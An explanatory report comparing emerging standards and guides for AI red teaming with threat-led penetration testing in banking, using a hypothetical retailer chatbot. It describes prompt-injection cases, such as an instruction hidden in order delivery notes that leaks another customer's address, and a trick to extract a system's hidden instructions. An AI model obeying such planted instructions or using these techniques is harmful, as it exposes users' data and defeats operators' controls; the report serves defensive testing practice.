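# Standards for AI Red Teaming and Its Reporting, Compared with Safety Assurance in Aviation, Medicine and Other Sectors

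## What red teaming is and what a standard would settle

AI red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make an AI system fail. The testers act as an attacker would, or as an ordinary user who happens on a weak point, and they record what went wrong and under what conditions. AI companies red team their models before release and often mention it when they announce a product, and governments have written it into policy, but practice varies widely. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that people from government, universities and industry at a December 2024 workshop acknowledged that no best practices for red teaming existed.

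Banks, aircraft makers, nuclear operators and drug companies work under long-standing rules about what counts as evidence of safety. A standard for red teaming would serve part of the same purpose for AI by defining the term, specifying which decisions testers must make and record, and setting out what readers can expect to find in the results.

### From war games to chatbots

Red teaming was practised before it had that name. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the US military with the term and traces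 the colour to the Soviets instead. In both accounts, some of one's own people played the enemy so that planners could see where their defences were weak.

Computer security took up the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began using red teams to assess classified systems, according to Majumdar and colleagues. The term now has a fairly settled meaning in that field. The glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, defines a *red team* as an authorised group that imitates a likely adversary's attack on an organisation to show what damage the attack would do and which defences work.

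The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* proposed similar exercises for AI. Microsoft set up its AI red team the same year, at first to look for conventional security holes and for inputs that fool a classifier (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, 2025). After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the term "red teaming" spread quickly and its meaning widened. It often came to mean getting a model to give hateful, false or dangerous replies, without any break-in. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tried this on the largest language models.

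In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), officially defined AI red teaming in the broad sense, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The flaws could include discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour as well as security holes. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

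Other official and expert definitions differ from the order's. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that testing under the order did not have to involve an attack, but most security definitions centre on one. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), treats red teaming as third-party evaluation, which, read literally, would exclude Microsoft's in-house team. NIST's outline for a testing standard, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), says that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI are "at odds" with other uses in AI and in other fields.

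The definition of red teaming determines who is qualified to do it and what they examine. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of red teaming in security, so security teams should acquire AI expertise and AI teams should also test the ordinary software around the model. Majumdar and colleagues want to return to the older military practice of questioning a plan before anyone carries it out. In their view, companies that only probe a finished model have lost most of the purpose of red teaming.

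### Red teaming and its neighbours

Suppose an online retailer runs a customer-service chatbot that uses a language model to write its replies. Once a customer logs in, the chatbot can look up orders, change a delivery address and issue refunds of up to $50. The retailer could examine the chatbot in several ways that people often confuse with red teaming.

For a benchmark evaluation, the retailer would give the chatbot 500 prepared requests, score every answer and calculate a percentage. It could then give a rival chatbot the same requests and compare the scores. Red teamers instead change their approach with each reply. One of Bullwinkel and colleagues' eight lessons is that benchmarks measure harms people have already defined, while red teaming takes more human effort but can find new harms and fit the search to a particular product.

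A penetration tester would test the retailer's security features, for example by checking whether an expired login still opens an account or whether an outdated component accepts a malicious file. Microsoft's team found such a component in an AI video-processing product. Most of the definitions that NIST collects under *penetration testing* involve attempts to get around a system's security features, often within set constraints. In computer security, NIST's glossary defines a *red team exercise* more broadly, as a test of the whole organisation under realistic conditions, whereas NIST's catalogue of security controls notes that penetration testing may happen mainly in a laboratory. A security red team might phone the retailer's help desk posing as a customer and see whether anyone became suspicious.

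An AI red team may do some of this too, but it also looks for failures that don't involve breaking through a security feature, such as the chatbot inventing a refund policy. Gillespie and colleagues cite a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a false statement that its customer-support chatbot made to a customer who had not attacked the system.

An audit is a check against stated criteria. An auditor would check whether the retailer ran the tests it claims to have run and fixed the problems they uncovered. Security researchers cited in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) warn against treating a red team exercise as an audit, because people may then share less about their weak points.

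Verification and validation are broader aims that several methods can serve. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, for instance that the chatbot never refunds more than $50. Validation checks that it suits its intended use, for instance that customers with a missing parcel get help. A chatbot could pass verification and fail validation if the specification left out something customers need. NIST takes both definitions from an existing quality-management standard and reserves "testing" for a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. An improvised red-teaming session hardly fits that definition of testing, though it is still an evaluation.

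### The choices in every exercise

Anyone who runs a red team exercise has to make much the same decisions, and Feffer and colleagues turned many of them into a bank of questions. An early decision is which version of the system to test. The version includes the model, its instructions, the filters around it and the tools it can use, and a change to any of these may change the result. Organizers also have to decide what access to give testers. Testers may use the same interface as any customer, or they may get the source code or a copy of the model without its safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitoring that keep it from causing harm.

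The threat model describes who might cause harm, by what means and to what end. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the harm and working backwards. For the retailer, one harm is that a stranger learns where a customer lives. That stranger might be an abusive former partner, who is patient and can open an account with the same shop. Bullwinkel and colleagues also include users who mean no harm in their threat models, and they consider a harmful reply probably worse when such a user elicits it than when an attacker does.

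The results depend on who does the testing and how long they have. Security engineers, doctors, paid members of the public and automated attack programs find different problems, and testers with little time tend to look where harmful replies are easy to get. The rules of engagement are an agreement on what testers may do, to which systems, and when they must stop. The retailer might allow attacks only on dummy accounts, and require testers to stop if a real customer's data appears.

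The severity scale ranks the findings, each of which documents one failure and the conditions under which it occurred. Ranking them is difficult because a language model can refuse a request once and grant it the next time. When Microsoft's team checked an image generator for gender stereotypes, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. The retailer would have to decide whether an address that leaks once in 50 attempts is as serious as one that leaks every time. It would also have to decide when to stop testing, which might be when the budget runs out, when the first grave flaw is found, or when a round of attack and repair yields nothing new. Finally, it would have to decide what goes into the report and who may read it.

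The scope of an exercise is the system version, harms, access and time it covers, along with what it leaves out. The table shows two scopes that the retailer could defend.

| Choice | Exercise A | Exercise B |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Whole chatbot, connected to a copy of the account database | Model and its instructions, with no accounts attached |
| Threat model | A fraudster after other customers' data or refunds | Any customer, polite or hostile |
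| Team | Four security specialists | 200 paid members of the public |
| Access | Source code and chat window | Chat window only |
| Time | Up to two weeks | 40 minutes each |
| Rules of engagement | Dummy accounts only, no contact with staff | No real personal details, and testers may quit at any time |
| Severity scale | Money or data lost | How false or offensive the reply is |
| Stopping point | First route into another account | End of the last session |
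| Report | Steps to reproduce the flaw, for engineers | Share of sessions with a bad reply, for managers |

Suppose that on the sixth day team A types an instruction into the delivery notes of an order, and the chatbot obeys it and prints another customer's address. This attack is called a prompt injection, and it works because language models do not reliably distinguish instructions from the data they are handling. Team A writes up one critical finding and stops. In exercise B, 23 of the 200 sessions contain a bad reply, mostly invented refund terms, and no address leaks because the exercise contains no addresses. A manager who saw only the second report would believe the accounts were safe, while one who saw only the first would fix the delivery notes and remain exposed to the problem Air Canada had, a chatbot that invents refund terms.

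Those numbers are invented, but measured scores also depend on the test method. NIST (2025) ran a pilot that tested AI applications with fixed prompts, with red teaming, and with people using them in realistic settings, and scored risk from 0 to 10. One travel planner's score rose from 0.72 on the fixed prompts to 2.88 under red teaming, while a meal planner's fell from 6.30 to 3.39. The fixed sets had only five prompts for travel and eight for meals, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the meal planner's result shows that red teaming does not always produce the higher risk score.

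### Kinds of document and their force

A standard could fix some of these choices for everyone and require testers to state the rest. How binding it is depends on the kind of document. International bodies such as ISO and IEC publish a formal standard after national committees reach a consensus. It is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes it compulsory. The same bodies also publish technical specifications, usually when a subject is still changing too fast for a full standard. A draft binds nobody and may be changed or abandoned. One example is NIST's testing outline, which NIST still listed as an outline in August 2026. It is meant to become a proposal to an international committee, where NIST will have no more say than other contributors.

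A government guide is an agency's advice. An industry manual, such as the lessons from Microsoft's team, describes what one company or trade group does, and others don't have to follow it. Companies that sign a code of practice commit themselves to its terms, and regulators may accept that as a sign of compliance where a law refers to the code. Only law binds everyone it covers, and breaking it can bring penalties. An executive order directs government agencies, and a president can revoke it at any time. The definition of red teaming in the 2023 order lasted less than 15 months.

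So the retailer could ignore an ISO document on red teaming for years, until its payment provider wrote the document into their contract.

People who want a red teaming standard disagree about what it should look like, and five views recur. The first is that red teaming should be a documented procedure, like other software testing. The second is that it should be a simulated attack on a live organisation, like those financial regulators use with banks. The third, held by engineers who look to aviation and nuclear power, is that it should be one part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The fourth, modelled on medicine, is that it should be a controlled trial, with a comparison group and a plan fixed in advance. The fifth is that a company's red team results are a claim for independent auditors to check. These views can be combined. The retailer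 could simulate an attack by a documented procedure, use the findings in a safety case and pay an auditor to examine the whole.

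## Red teaming as a documented test procedure

Software testers normally write down what they will test, how they will test it and what would count as a failure, and they keep records so that others can repeat the work. People who see red teaming as a documented test procedure want red teamers to do the same. In the online retailer's two exercises, only team A could have found the leaked address, because team B tested a chatbot with no accounts attached. A shared procedure would have required both teams to list the components they tested.

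A documented procedure would also help when the retailer repairs the flaw. To check whether the repair worked, the engineers need the exact text that team A typed into the delivery notes, the version of the chatbot that followed it and the number of attempts it took. An auditor tracing a finding back to its evidence needs the same records. A company that has never run a red team exercise can learn from a procedure whom to involve, what to ask of a contractor and when to alert the engineers. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) is mainly for managers and executives at AI companies, and much of it covers decisions they must make before testing begins.

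### The software-testing model

The model for a documented test procedure is ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a series of international standards for software testing. Its second part describes testing as a set of processes. An organisation sets a general test policy. Managers plan, monitor and close each round of testing. Testers design the tests, prepare an environment, run the tests and report anything that goes wrong. The basic unit is the test case, which consists of preconditions, inputs and expected results.

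In November 2025 ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a technical specification on how to apply the 29119 series to AI. Testers who follow it choose their methods according to the risks of the system and its development. Part 7 of the 42119 series will deal with red teaming. According to the scope that ISO/IEC (2025) registered in April 2025, it will define terms and cover how to identify risks and attack vectors, plan and run an assessment, and document and report the findings. The methods will follow the 29119 processes "as appropriate", and the document is intended for every type of AI system.

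Part 7 is a long way from publication. Its last recorded stage is 20.00, at which a committee has registered a new project and a working group starts drafting. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the German standards body's entry for the project, still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026. The entry assigns the work jointly to the ISO/IEC committees for AI and for software engineering. The software engineering committee also maintains 29119, which helps to explain why the project treats red teaming as a kind of test.

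Part 7's scope mentions only findings and does not settle whether red teamers should look for flaws or measure how common they are. Someone looking for flaws drops unpromising attacks and follows up promising ones, while someone measuring has to repeat the same attack under the same conditions, even when it reveals nothing new. A companion project that Singapore announced in April 2026, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, is closer to measurement. ISO describes it as quality assessment for generative AI systems that take and return text, with red teaming among the methods and guidance on how to interpret the results. A working group has prepared a draft. It builds on Part 7, which is also unfinished.

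Both scopes refer to AI systems, which also leaves it unclear what a company should test when it releases a model without a product. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants testers to attack the whole system, because many companies use a model that another firm operates, and a well-tested model does not make the product around it secure. That advice suits the retailer, but a company that publishes a model for others to build on has no finished product to attack and can only guess at the filters, tools and databases its customers will add.

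### Fifteen steps and one document-search system

The Japan AI Safety Institute released the first version of its red teaming guide in September 2024. For version 1.10, of March 2025, it ran an exercise on a retrieval-augmented generation system, which searches a company's internal documents and passes what it finds to a language model that writes the answer. The system's users were employees who worked on computer security. The institute published the paperwork from the exercise as a sample, from the first plan to the proposed fixes.

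The guide's 15 steps match the processes of the software-testing standard fairly well. The table pairs the two, using the retailer's chatbot as an example.

| Process in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2 | Steps in the Japanese guide | What the retailer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and planning | 1 Decide to form a red team; 2 find money and people; 3 plan the exercise; 5 agree whom to alert in an emergency; 6 write risk scenarios | Decide that a leaked address is among the worst outcomes |
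| Test design | 7 Write attack scenarios; 8 write the attack inputs | Plan to hide an instruction in the delivery notes |
| Test environment | 4 Prepare the environment; 10 clean up afterwards | Create dummy accounts, and delete them at the end |
| Test execution | 8 Run the attacks; 9 keep records | Place the order, and save the chatbot's reply |
| Incident reporting | 11 Analyse the results; 12 write the results report | Describe the leak and how to reproduce it |
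| Test completion | 13 Write the final report | Tell management what the leak could cost |
| Repair, which the testing standard leaves to developers | 14 Draw up an improvement plan; 15 follow up | Change how the chatbot reads notes, then attack again |

During planning, the team records whether the company bought each component, adapted it from open-source software or built it, because this affects how the component can be tested. Testers can examine the inside of a component that the company built. With a commercial model, they can usually only send inputs and watch the outputs, and the supplier's terms may cap the number of inputs. The team also chooses whether to test the live system or a copy. Attacks on the live system may slow it down for customers or trigger its alarms, while a copy may behave differently from the original.

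A risk scenario describes something that could go wrong and the damage it would do. The attackers name the parts of the system that concern them, data scientists and security staff judge how feasible an attack would be, and managers estimate the damage to the business. In the sample, the team first decided how strictly the system had to meet each of ten safety criteria. They set a low requirement for fairness because only employees would see the answers. They set a high requirement for control of harmful output, but allowed the system to explain hacking methods because users who work in security may need to understand them. The system still should not provide pornography or any information on chemical weapons.

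The team wrote seven risk scenarios. In one, a malicious prompt makes the system abandon its intended behaviour and leak confidential information. In another, an administrator uploads a document by mistake and unauthorised employees can read it. In an annex to the guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute gives an example of a scale for scoring each scenario, though organisations may use their own. The team can give one to three points for the feasibility of the attack and one to three for its impact, then add them. If the total is 5 or 6, the company should act on the current system. If it is 3 or 4, the company may wait until it next replaces the system, and if it is 2, the company need not act.

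An attack scenario describes how someone could bring the risk about, including where they would get in and which techniques they would combine. The sample has three scenarios for each risk, 21 in total. One tests whether a harmful input can get past the filters in front of the model, another whether the model will produce a harmful output, and the third whether that output can get past the filters behind the model. The team left out the three scenarios about mismatched access rights because the environment did not manage such rights.

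Before attacking the whole system, the testers tried about 10,000 stock attack prompts on the model alone to learn which kinds of attack worked. Automated tools make such a scan easy to run, but the institute warns that they report many false successes, so experts have to check the results by hand. The testers then worked backwards from the harm they wanted to cause and wrote 70 step-by-step procedures for the full system. They ran 61 of these, along with 12 adapted procedures and 27 new ones.

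Testers need to record enough detail for someone to reproduce an attack after the repair. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises them to save every log their tools can produce, route manual attacks through a program that captures each input, and take a screenshot when an attack succeeds. If they find a grave flaw, they should tell the people responsible immediately rather than wait for the report. If they decide against an attack for ethical, legal or social reasons but the risk is high, they should still include the scenario in the report.

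After the attacks, the attackers write a results report describing the successful attacks, the risks they pose to the system and possible repairs, and the system's managers check it for factual errors. The managers then write a final report, in which they assess the likely damage to the business and list possible repairs. The Japanese edition of the guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2025), has a sample final report as a supplement. The sample lists seven attacks that worked or may have worked and groups them under three vulnerabilities.

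| Vulnerability | One attack that revealed it | Rating | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Testers wrote that the required output format was wrong and had the system print a sentence of their choice | Medium | Separate the developer's instructions from the user's text, and filter attempts to override them |
| Poor filtering of confidential documents | Testers asked for summaries of documents containing phrases such as "internal only" | Medium | Scan documents for such phrases at upload, and tie access to the level of confidentiality |
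| Possible leak of the system's hidden instructions | Testers pretended that those instructions applied only to questions in English, then asked to see them in Japanese | Low | Detect and block requests for the instructions |

The managers rank the repairs by urgency in the improvement plan, which the company's executives approve. The red team then disbands, and the company checks that each repair works, repeating the attack if necessary. The institute wants further exercises when the model, its instructions or its surroundings change.

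Because all of this is written down, an outsider can check it, and checking the sample turns up two discrepancies. The final report gives one risk with medium impact and low feasibility a score of 4, although its own table gives 3. This error doesn't change the risk's rating, since both scores count as medium. The second discrepancy is larger and does matter. In the planning sheet, the team rated malicious prompts and mistaken uploads high for both impact and feasibility, which would give a score of 6 and call for immediate action. The final report rates the feasibility of prompt injection low and the document problem medium for both impact and feasibility, and it concludes that nothing needs urgent repair.

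The exercise may have justified the lower ratings, since most of the attacks failed and the report calls the system robust overall. But the report does not explain why the ratings fell. The guide requires the attackers to be independent of the people who manage the system, yet those managers write the final report and so rate the flaws in their own product. The documentation lets a reader notice the change in ratings but does not prevent it.

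### How the other documents compare

In January 2025, OWASP, a non-profit community of software-security specialists, announced its *Gen AI Red Teaming Guide* as a "structured, risk-based methodology" (OWASP, 2025). The guide covers weaknesses in the model, prompt injection, and faults in how a product connects the model to other software. It includes a checklist for each phase of the work, starting with the model and then its implementation. A manager could use the checklists to see what a contractor had left out.

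OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (October 20, 2026) has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The attack surface is every point at which an attacker could reach the system, and persistence means keeping access after the first break-in. The phases follow the order of an attack, whereas the steps in the Japanese guide follow a proposal through a company. The manual would probably be more useful to a tester, and the Japanese guide to an executive approving a budget. The argument for a documented procedure is that it can be repeated, and NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security, praises the manual for offering "a repeatable process rather than a collection of ad-hoc tricks".

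The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published a guide in 2025 for red teaming AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Testers have more to examine in an agent than in a chatbot, including its permissions, memory and interactions with other agents.

ETSI, a European standards organisation, has gone further than the voluntary manuals on how to organise a test. Its standard EN 304 223 sets security requirements for AI, and testing is one of them. According to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, developers who follow the standard must test a system's security before release, and the companies that operate the system are expected to test it again before they deploy it. The tests have to cover misuse, manipulation and attempts to extract sensitive information. ETSI also encourages companies to bring in independent testers, though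 HackerOne sells access to such testers and so has a reason to stress that part.

NIST's work is closer to measurement. Its January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks for language models. That draft and the outline for a testing standard contain advice a red team could use on stating a test's objective and recording its conditions, but neither is a guide to carrying out attacks.

| Document | Who wrote it | What it asks of a tester | Who must follow it |
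|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, 2025 | International committee of ISO and IEC | Choose tests according to risk and apply the 29119 series to AI | Nobody, unless a law, regulator or contract requires it |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, draft | Joint group of AI and software-engineering committees | Plan, run, document and report a red team exercise | Nobody, as it is a draft |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, draft | International committee of ISO and IEC | Assess the quality of text-based generative AI, partly by red teaming | Nobody, as it is a draft |
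| *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety*, 2025 | Japan AI Safety Institute | Complete 15 steps, from the decision to test to the check on repairs | Nobody; it is government advice |
| *Gen AI Red Teaming Guide*, 2025 | OWASP | Work through checklists for the model and the product around it | Nobody; it is an industry guide |
| *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, 2026 | OWASP | Go through eight phases and produce findings that others can reproduce | Nobody; it is an industry manual |
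| Guide to red teaming agents, 2025 | Cloud Security Alliance | Attack an agent's permissions, memory, goals and links to other agents | Nobody; it is an industry guide |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Test security before release and again before deployment | Companies that adopt it, or that a law or contract binds to it |
| Outline for a testing standard, 2025 | NIST | Define the aim of a test and specify how to carry it out | Nobody, as it is an outline |
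| AI 800-2, draft of 2026 | NIST | Run automated benchmarks carefully and report how | Nobody, as it is a draft |

Companies can currently choose among several detailed red teaming procedures, but they usually don't have to follow any of them unless a contract names one.

### Objections, and what the drafters can reply

The oldest objection is that a test case needs an expected result, and nobody can write down in advance the correct reply to a hostile message. A software tester can specify that the correct refund for a $40 parcel is $40, but a language model may refuse a hostile message in many different ways and give a different answer the next day. Even a rule for judging replies depends on how the system is used. An explanation of a hacking method was acceptable from the document-search system, whose users worked in security, but the same explanation from the retailer's chatbot would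 be a failure.

In its guide, the Japan AI Safety Institute concedes that results are hard to reproduce. It tells testers to agree beforehand on what counts as a successful attack and how many times they will try it, and to log the test conditions. Testers therefore use a rule for recognising failure instead of comparing each output with an expected one. To test for a leaked address, for example, they check whether the reply contains it. The Institute leaves testers to decide how many attempts are enough, which is a statistical question.

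Other harms are harder to recognise, including one in the sample exercise. The team had set a high requirement for preventing false information. It had also planted two documents for attacks to find, a confidential one supposedly filed by mistake and a poisoned one supposedly slipped in by an attacker. Three attack scenarios dealt with poisoned data. The testers exposed the confidential document, but none of the three vulnerabilities in the Japan AI Safety Institute's final report concerns false answers drawn from the poisoned one. According to the report, nobody checked whether the system's answers were true. The team had therefore completed its steps without testing the quality it had marked as important. A stricter procedure could have caught this by requiring a rule for judging each attack before anyone ran it.

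Professional red teamers also worry that a company could follow a procedure without skill, holding every meeting and filling in every form but running only feeble attacks. The sample gives this worry some support. The 61 procedures that the testers had written in advance produced four of the seven successes. The 39 that they adapted or invented during testing produced the other three, including the only sign that the system might reveal its hidden instructions. If the testers had used only the procedures written in advance, they would have missed that vulnerability and reported two instead of three.

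Every attack that exposed the confidential document followed a procedure written in advance. Success rates were similar, at about 7 per cent for the prepared attacks and 8 per cent for the rest, and seven successes in one exercise are too few to make the difference meaningful. The results suggest that testers need time for both prepared and unprepared attacks.

In the Japanese guide, prepared attacks are only a starting point, and testers should change them as they see how the system responds. The institute says that manual testing depends on the tester's knowledge, and it recommends outside specialists for companies without their own, such as doctors and lawyers for a medical system. OWASP has published separate criteria for choosing a red teaming provider. These measures are reasonable, but they make the quality of an exercise depend on the testers rather than on the procedure. Two companies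 could produce equally complete reports even if one hired experts and the other hired whoever was available. The institute itself cautions that real attackers may still succeed even when every attack in an exercise fails.

AI also changes faster than committees can write standards. Part 7 was still a registered project 16 months after it began. The newest version of the Japanese guide, from March 2025, presents AI agents as tools that help the attacker. It contains little about attacks on agents themselves, although it does cover some of the dangers they bring, such as add-ons with too many permissions and programs that run whatever commands a model writes. The guide fits the retailer's chatbot well, but it would not fit an agent that negotiated with suppliers for days and remembered what they had told it.

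Guidance documents deal with this in different ways. The Japanese institute promises to revise its guide as needed. OWASP can publish without waiting for national committees to agree, and its 2026 manual covers agents as well as systems that handle images and sound. Part 7 is meant to be "technology-agnostic", so that it need not change with each new kind of product. Such a text will age slowly because it leaves out particular attacks, but testers then have to look those up elsewhere. The Japanese guide already works partly this way, referring readers to OWASP's list of the ten main vulnerabilities in language-model applications for ideas. A standard could fix the planning, records and reports for years, while a separate list of attacks changed every few months. The committee would still have to decide who keeps that list, and whether a tester who used last year's version had followed the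 standard.

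## Red teaming as a simulated attack, on the model of banking

People who take banking as their model ask whether a realistic attacker could succeed against the whole organisation on an ordinary working day. Such an attacker looks for the easiest way in, which may be software, a careless supplier or a helpful employee. A list of attacks, even one revised often, mostly records what earlier attackers did. On this view, testers should therefore be free to choose their attacks, and a standard should specify who takes part, how realistic the test must be and what the organisation must do afterwards.

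Team A's rules barred it from contacting the retailer's staff, so it could not learn whether a fraudster could get a customer's address by phoning the help desk, or whether anyone would have noticed. If the retailer's security staff cut off a thief after one address, its customers may be safer than those of a rival whose chatbot is harder to fool but whose staff never check the logs. Testing only the chatbot would not reveal this difference.

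Financial regulators have turned this idea into rules for *threat-led penetration testing*, which simulates an attack on a live organisation using intelligence about its real attackers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) distinguishes this from ordinary penetration testing, which often examines only one system.

### From a British scheme to EU law

British regulators have used a scheme called CBEST since 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes it as "a guiding framework rather than a detailed prescriptive methodology". A regulator can request a test as part of normal supervision or after an incident, and a firm can volunteer for one.

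The European Central Bank (ECB) maintains a similar framework, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), which national authorities can choose whether to adopt. The EU later made such tests compulsory for its most important financial institutions through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025. The Commission's regulation sets out the details, closely following TIBER-EU. Banks can use TIBER-EU as a handbook, but the ECB (2025) notes that only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding.

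The EU rules cover systemically important banks, clearing houses, securities depositories, and the largest exchanges, insurers and payment firms. A payment firm is covered if it handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. The authority can excuse an institution if its size or risk does not justify a test. The European Commission limits the requirement because the tests are complex and can cause damage.

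### How a bank test runs

An EU test begins when the authority notifies the bank. The bank appoints someone to lead a small *control team*, which manages the test from inside. Within three months of the notification, the bank sends the authority a project plan and a code name for the test. Within six months, it also submits a scope document, which its management body must approve. The document lists every critical function of the bank, such as making payments, and explains why the test includes or omits it. For each system behind an included function, the bank proposes a *flag*, an objective for the attackers to reach, such as the ability to alter payment records. In CBEST, the regulator chooses the business services to test, and the firm proposes the systems that support them.

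The EU rules allow only the control team, the management body, the testers, the intelligence provider and the authority to know about the test. The employees who defend the bank's systems, known as the *blue team*, must not know, because they would probably be more alert than usual and distort the result. British regulators even postpone their assessment of a firm's own intelligence staff until the attack is over, so that the questions do not reveal the test.

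Next, an outside company studies who might attack the bank and what they could find out about it. It looks for stolen passwords, revealing posts by employees, and information about the bank for sale on the dark web. This research typically takes about four weeks. The company then proposes attack scenarios based on different attackers, and the head of the control team selects at least three. Between them, the scenarios must cover interrupted service, corrupted data and leaked secrets. At most one may involve a threat for which there is no current intelligence.

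A separate group of testers carries out the attack. One company may supply both groups, but the intelligence staff must not report to the testers. The separation makes it harder for testers to pick only the threats that suit their skills.

The EU rules also set minimum levels of experience. The intelligence provider must supply three references and assign a manager with at least five years' experience in the field and a colleague with at least two. An outside testing company must supply five references and assign a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red teaming, along with two testers with at least two years each. In exceptional circumstances a bank may hire people who fall short of these requirements, provided it takes measures against the added risk and records them. In Britain, the Bank of England accredits the companies, which must employ people who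 have passed specialist examinations.

The testers then attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks, reporting to the control team and the authority at least weekly. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) calls the scenarios "not a prescriptive playbook" and says the testers should look for another route when one is blocked. If they run out of options or time, the control team may give them a *leg-up*, such as access to an internal network. This partly makes up for their disadvantages, since real criminals may have months to prepare and can ignore the law. It also lets the bank learn what would happen if its outer defences failed. The testers must list every leg-up in their report so that readers can tell which break-ins were assisted.

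Once the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders that it was a test. The testers have four weeks to submit their report, which covers the attacks that failed as well as those that worked. The defenders write their own report, listing the steps they detected and the log entries that prove it. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two sides must meet and replay it step by step. A step that appears only in the testers' report is one the defenders failed to detect. The two sides also work together on attacks that the testers had no chance to try, an exercise known as *purple teaming*.

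The authority checks that both reports are complete, and the bank then has eight weeks to submit a summary and a remediation plan. For each finding, the plan must give the root cause, the proposed repair, the expected completion date and the staff responsible. It must also explain the risk of leaving the flaw unrepaired. British regulators track repairs for six to 12 months, or longer if necessary, and the firm must confirm when each is complete.

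Finally, an EU authority issues an attestation. It must include the dates of the test, the functions in scope, any of these that the testers did not test, and the documents the authority examined. It does not have to include the result, so the attestation for a bank whose testers captured every flag could look the same as one for a bank whose testers captured none. The ECB regards this as appropriate because the test has no pass or fail and is meant to help the bank improve. The attestation also lets authorities in other countries recognise the test without repeating it.

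| | CBEST | TIBER-EU | EU regulation 2025/1190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Regulators request it as part of supervision | Authorities may adopt it | Binding on the institutions it covers |
| Intelligence provider | Outside company accredited by the Bank of England | Outside company | Outside company |
| Testers | Outside company accredited by the Bank of England | Normally an outside company | Outside company at least every third test; the bank's own staff otherwise, if the authority approves |
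| Length of the attack | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks | At least 12 weeks |
| Frequency | On request, or after an incident | Normally every three years | At least every three years under DORA, though the authority may change this |
| Work with the defenders afterwards | Interviews and a review workshop | Replay within ten weeks | Replay within ten weeks |
| Follow-up | Regulator tracks the repairs | Remediation plan and attestation | Remediation plan and attestation |

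DORA's three-year interval comes from Articles 26 and 27, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025). A British test usually takes nine to 12 months, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*. An EU test can take more than a year if the bank uses all the time allowed for preparation and reporting.

Regulators believe the effort is worthwhile. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) credits the scheme with providing "strong assurance" and making important firms more resilient. However, the Bank runs the scheme, so this assessment is not independent. It is also hard to know how many break-ins the tests have prevented. Comparing tested banks with untested ones would not show this, since regulators choose to test the banks that are largest and most attractive to attackers.

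### What AI red teams have borrowed

*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, written mainly by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, supports its case for joining the two kinds of red teaming with a review of 99 papers about AI and 69 about security. None of the security papers described an attack on an AI component. None of the AI papers described an attack on the ordinary software around a model, or a stage before the test in which the two sides agreed on its terms. This gap suggests that many researchers test a model without asking how someone would attack the product built on it. However, published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do in private, and Microsoft's team has found flaws in ordinary software.

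The paper recommends written rules of engagement and divides the duties between the *host*, which owns the system, and the red team.

| Matter | Duties of the host | Duties of the red team |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Set the scope, the attackers to imitate and the results it wants | Advise from experience, then follow the rules and put the host's goals first |
| Legal protection | Protect testers who act in good faith | Act in good faith and stay within the limits |
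| Disclosure | Publish a policy, and allow testers to publish flaws after a grace period | Report flaws according to the policy |
| Coordination with others affected | Decide who will do it, and keep the red team informed | Do it if responsible, and otherwise consider asking about progress |

For the retailer, these rules would specify whether testers may phone the help desk and whether they could face legal action for doing so. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, the usage policies of leading AI companies often fail to give legal protection to researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

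The table has two parties, whereas a bank test has five: the control team, the defenders, the testers, the intelligence provider and the authority. The difference matters because a host that sets its own scope can leave out anything it doesn't want tested. The retailer might exclude the help desk, for example, because its managers suspect it would fail. Its testers would have nobody to tell, whereas testers in Britain must tell the regulator if they suspect that a firm has excluded vulnerable systems, warned its security staff or pressed for a more favourable report.

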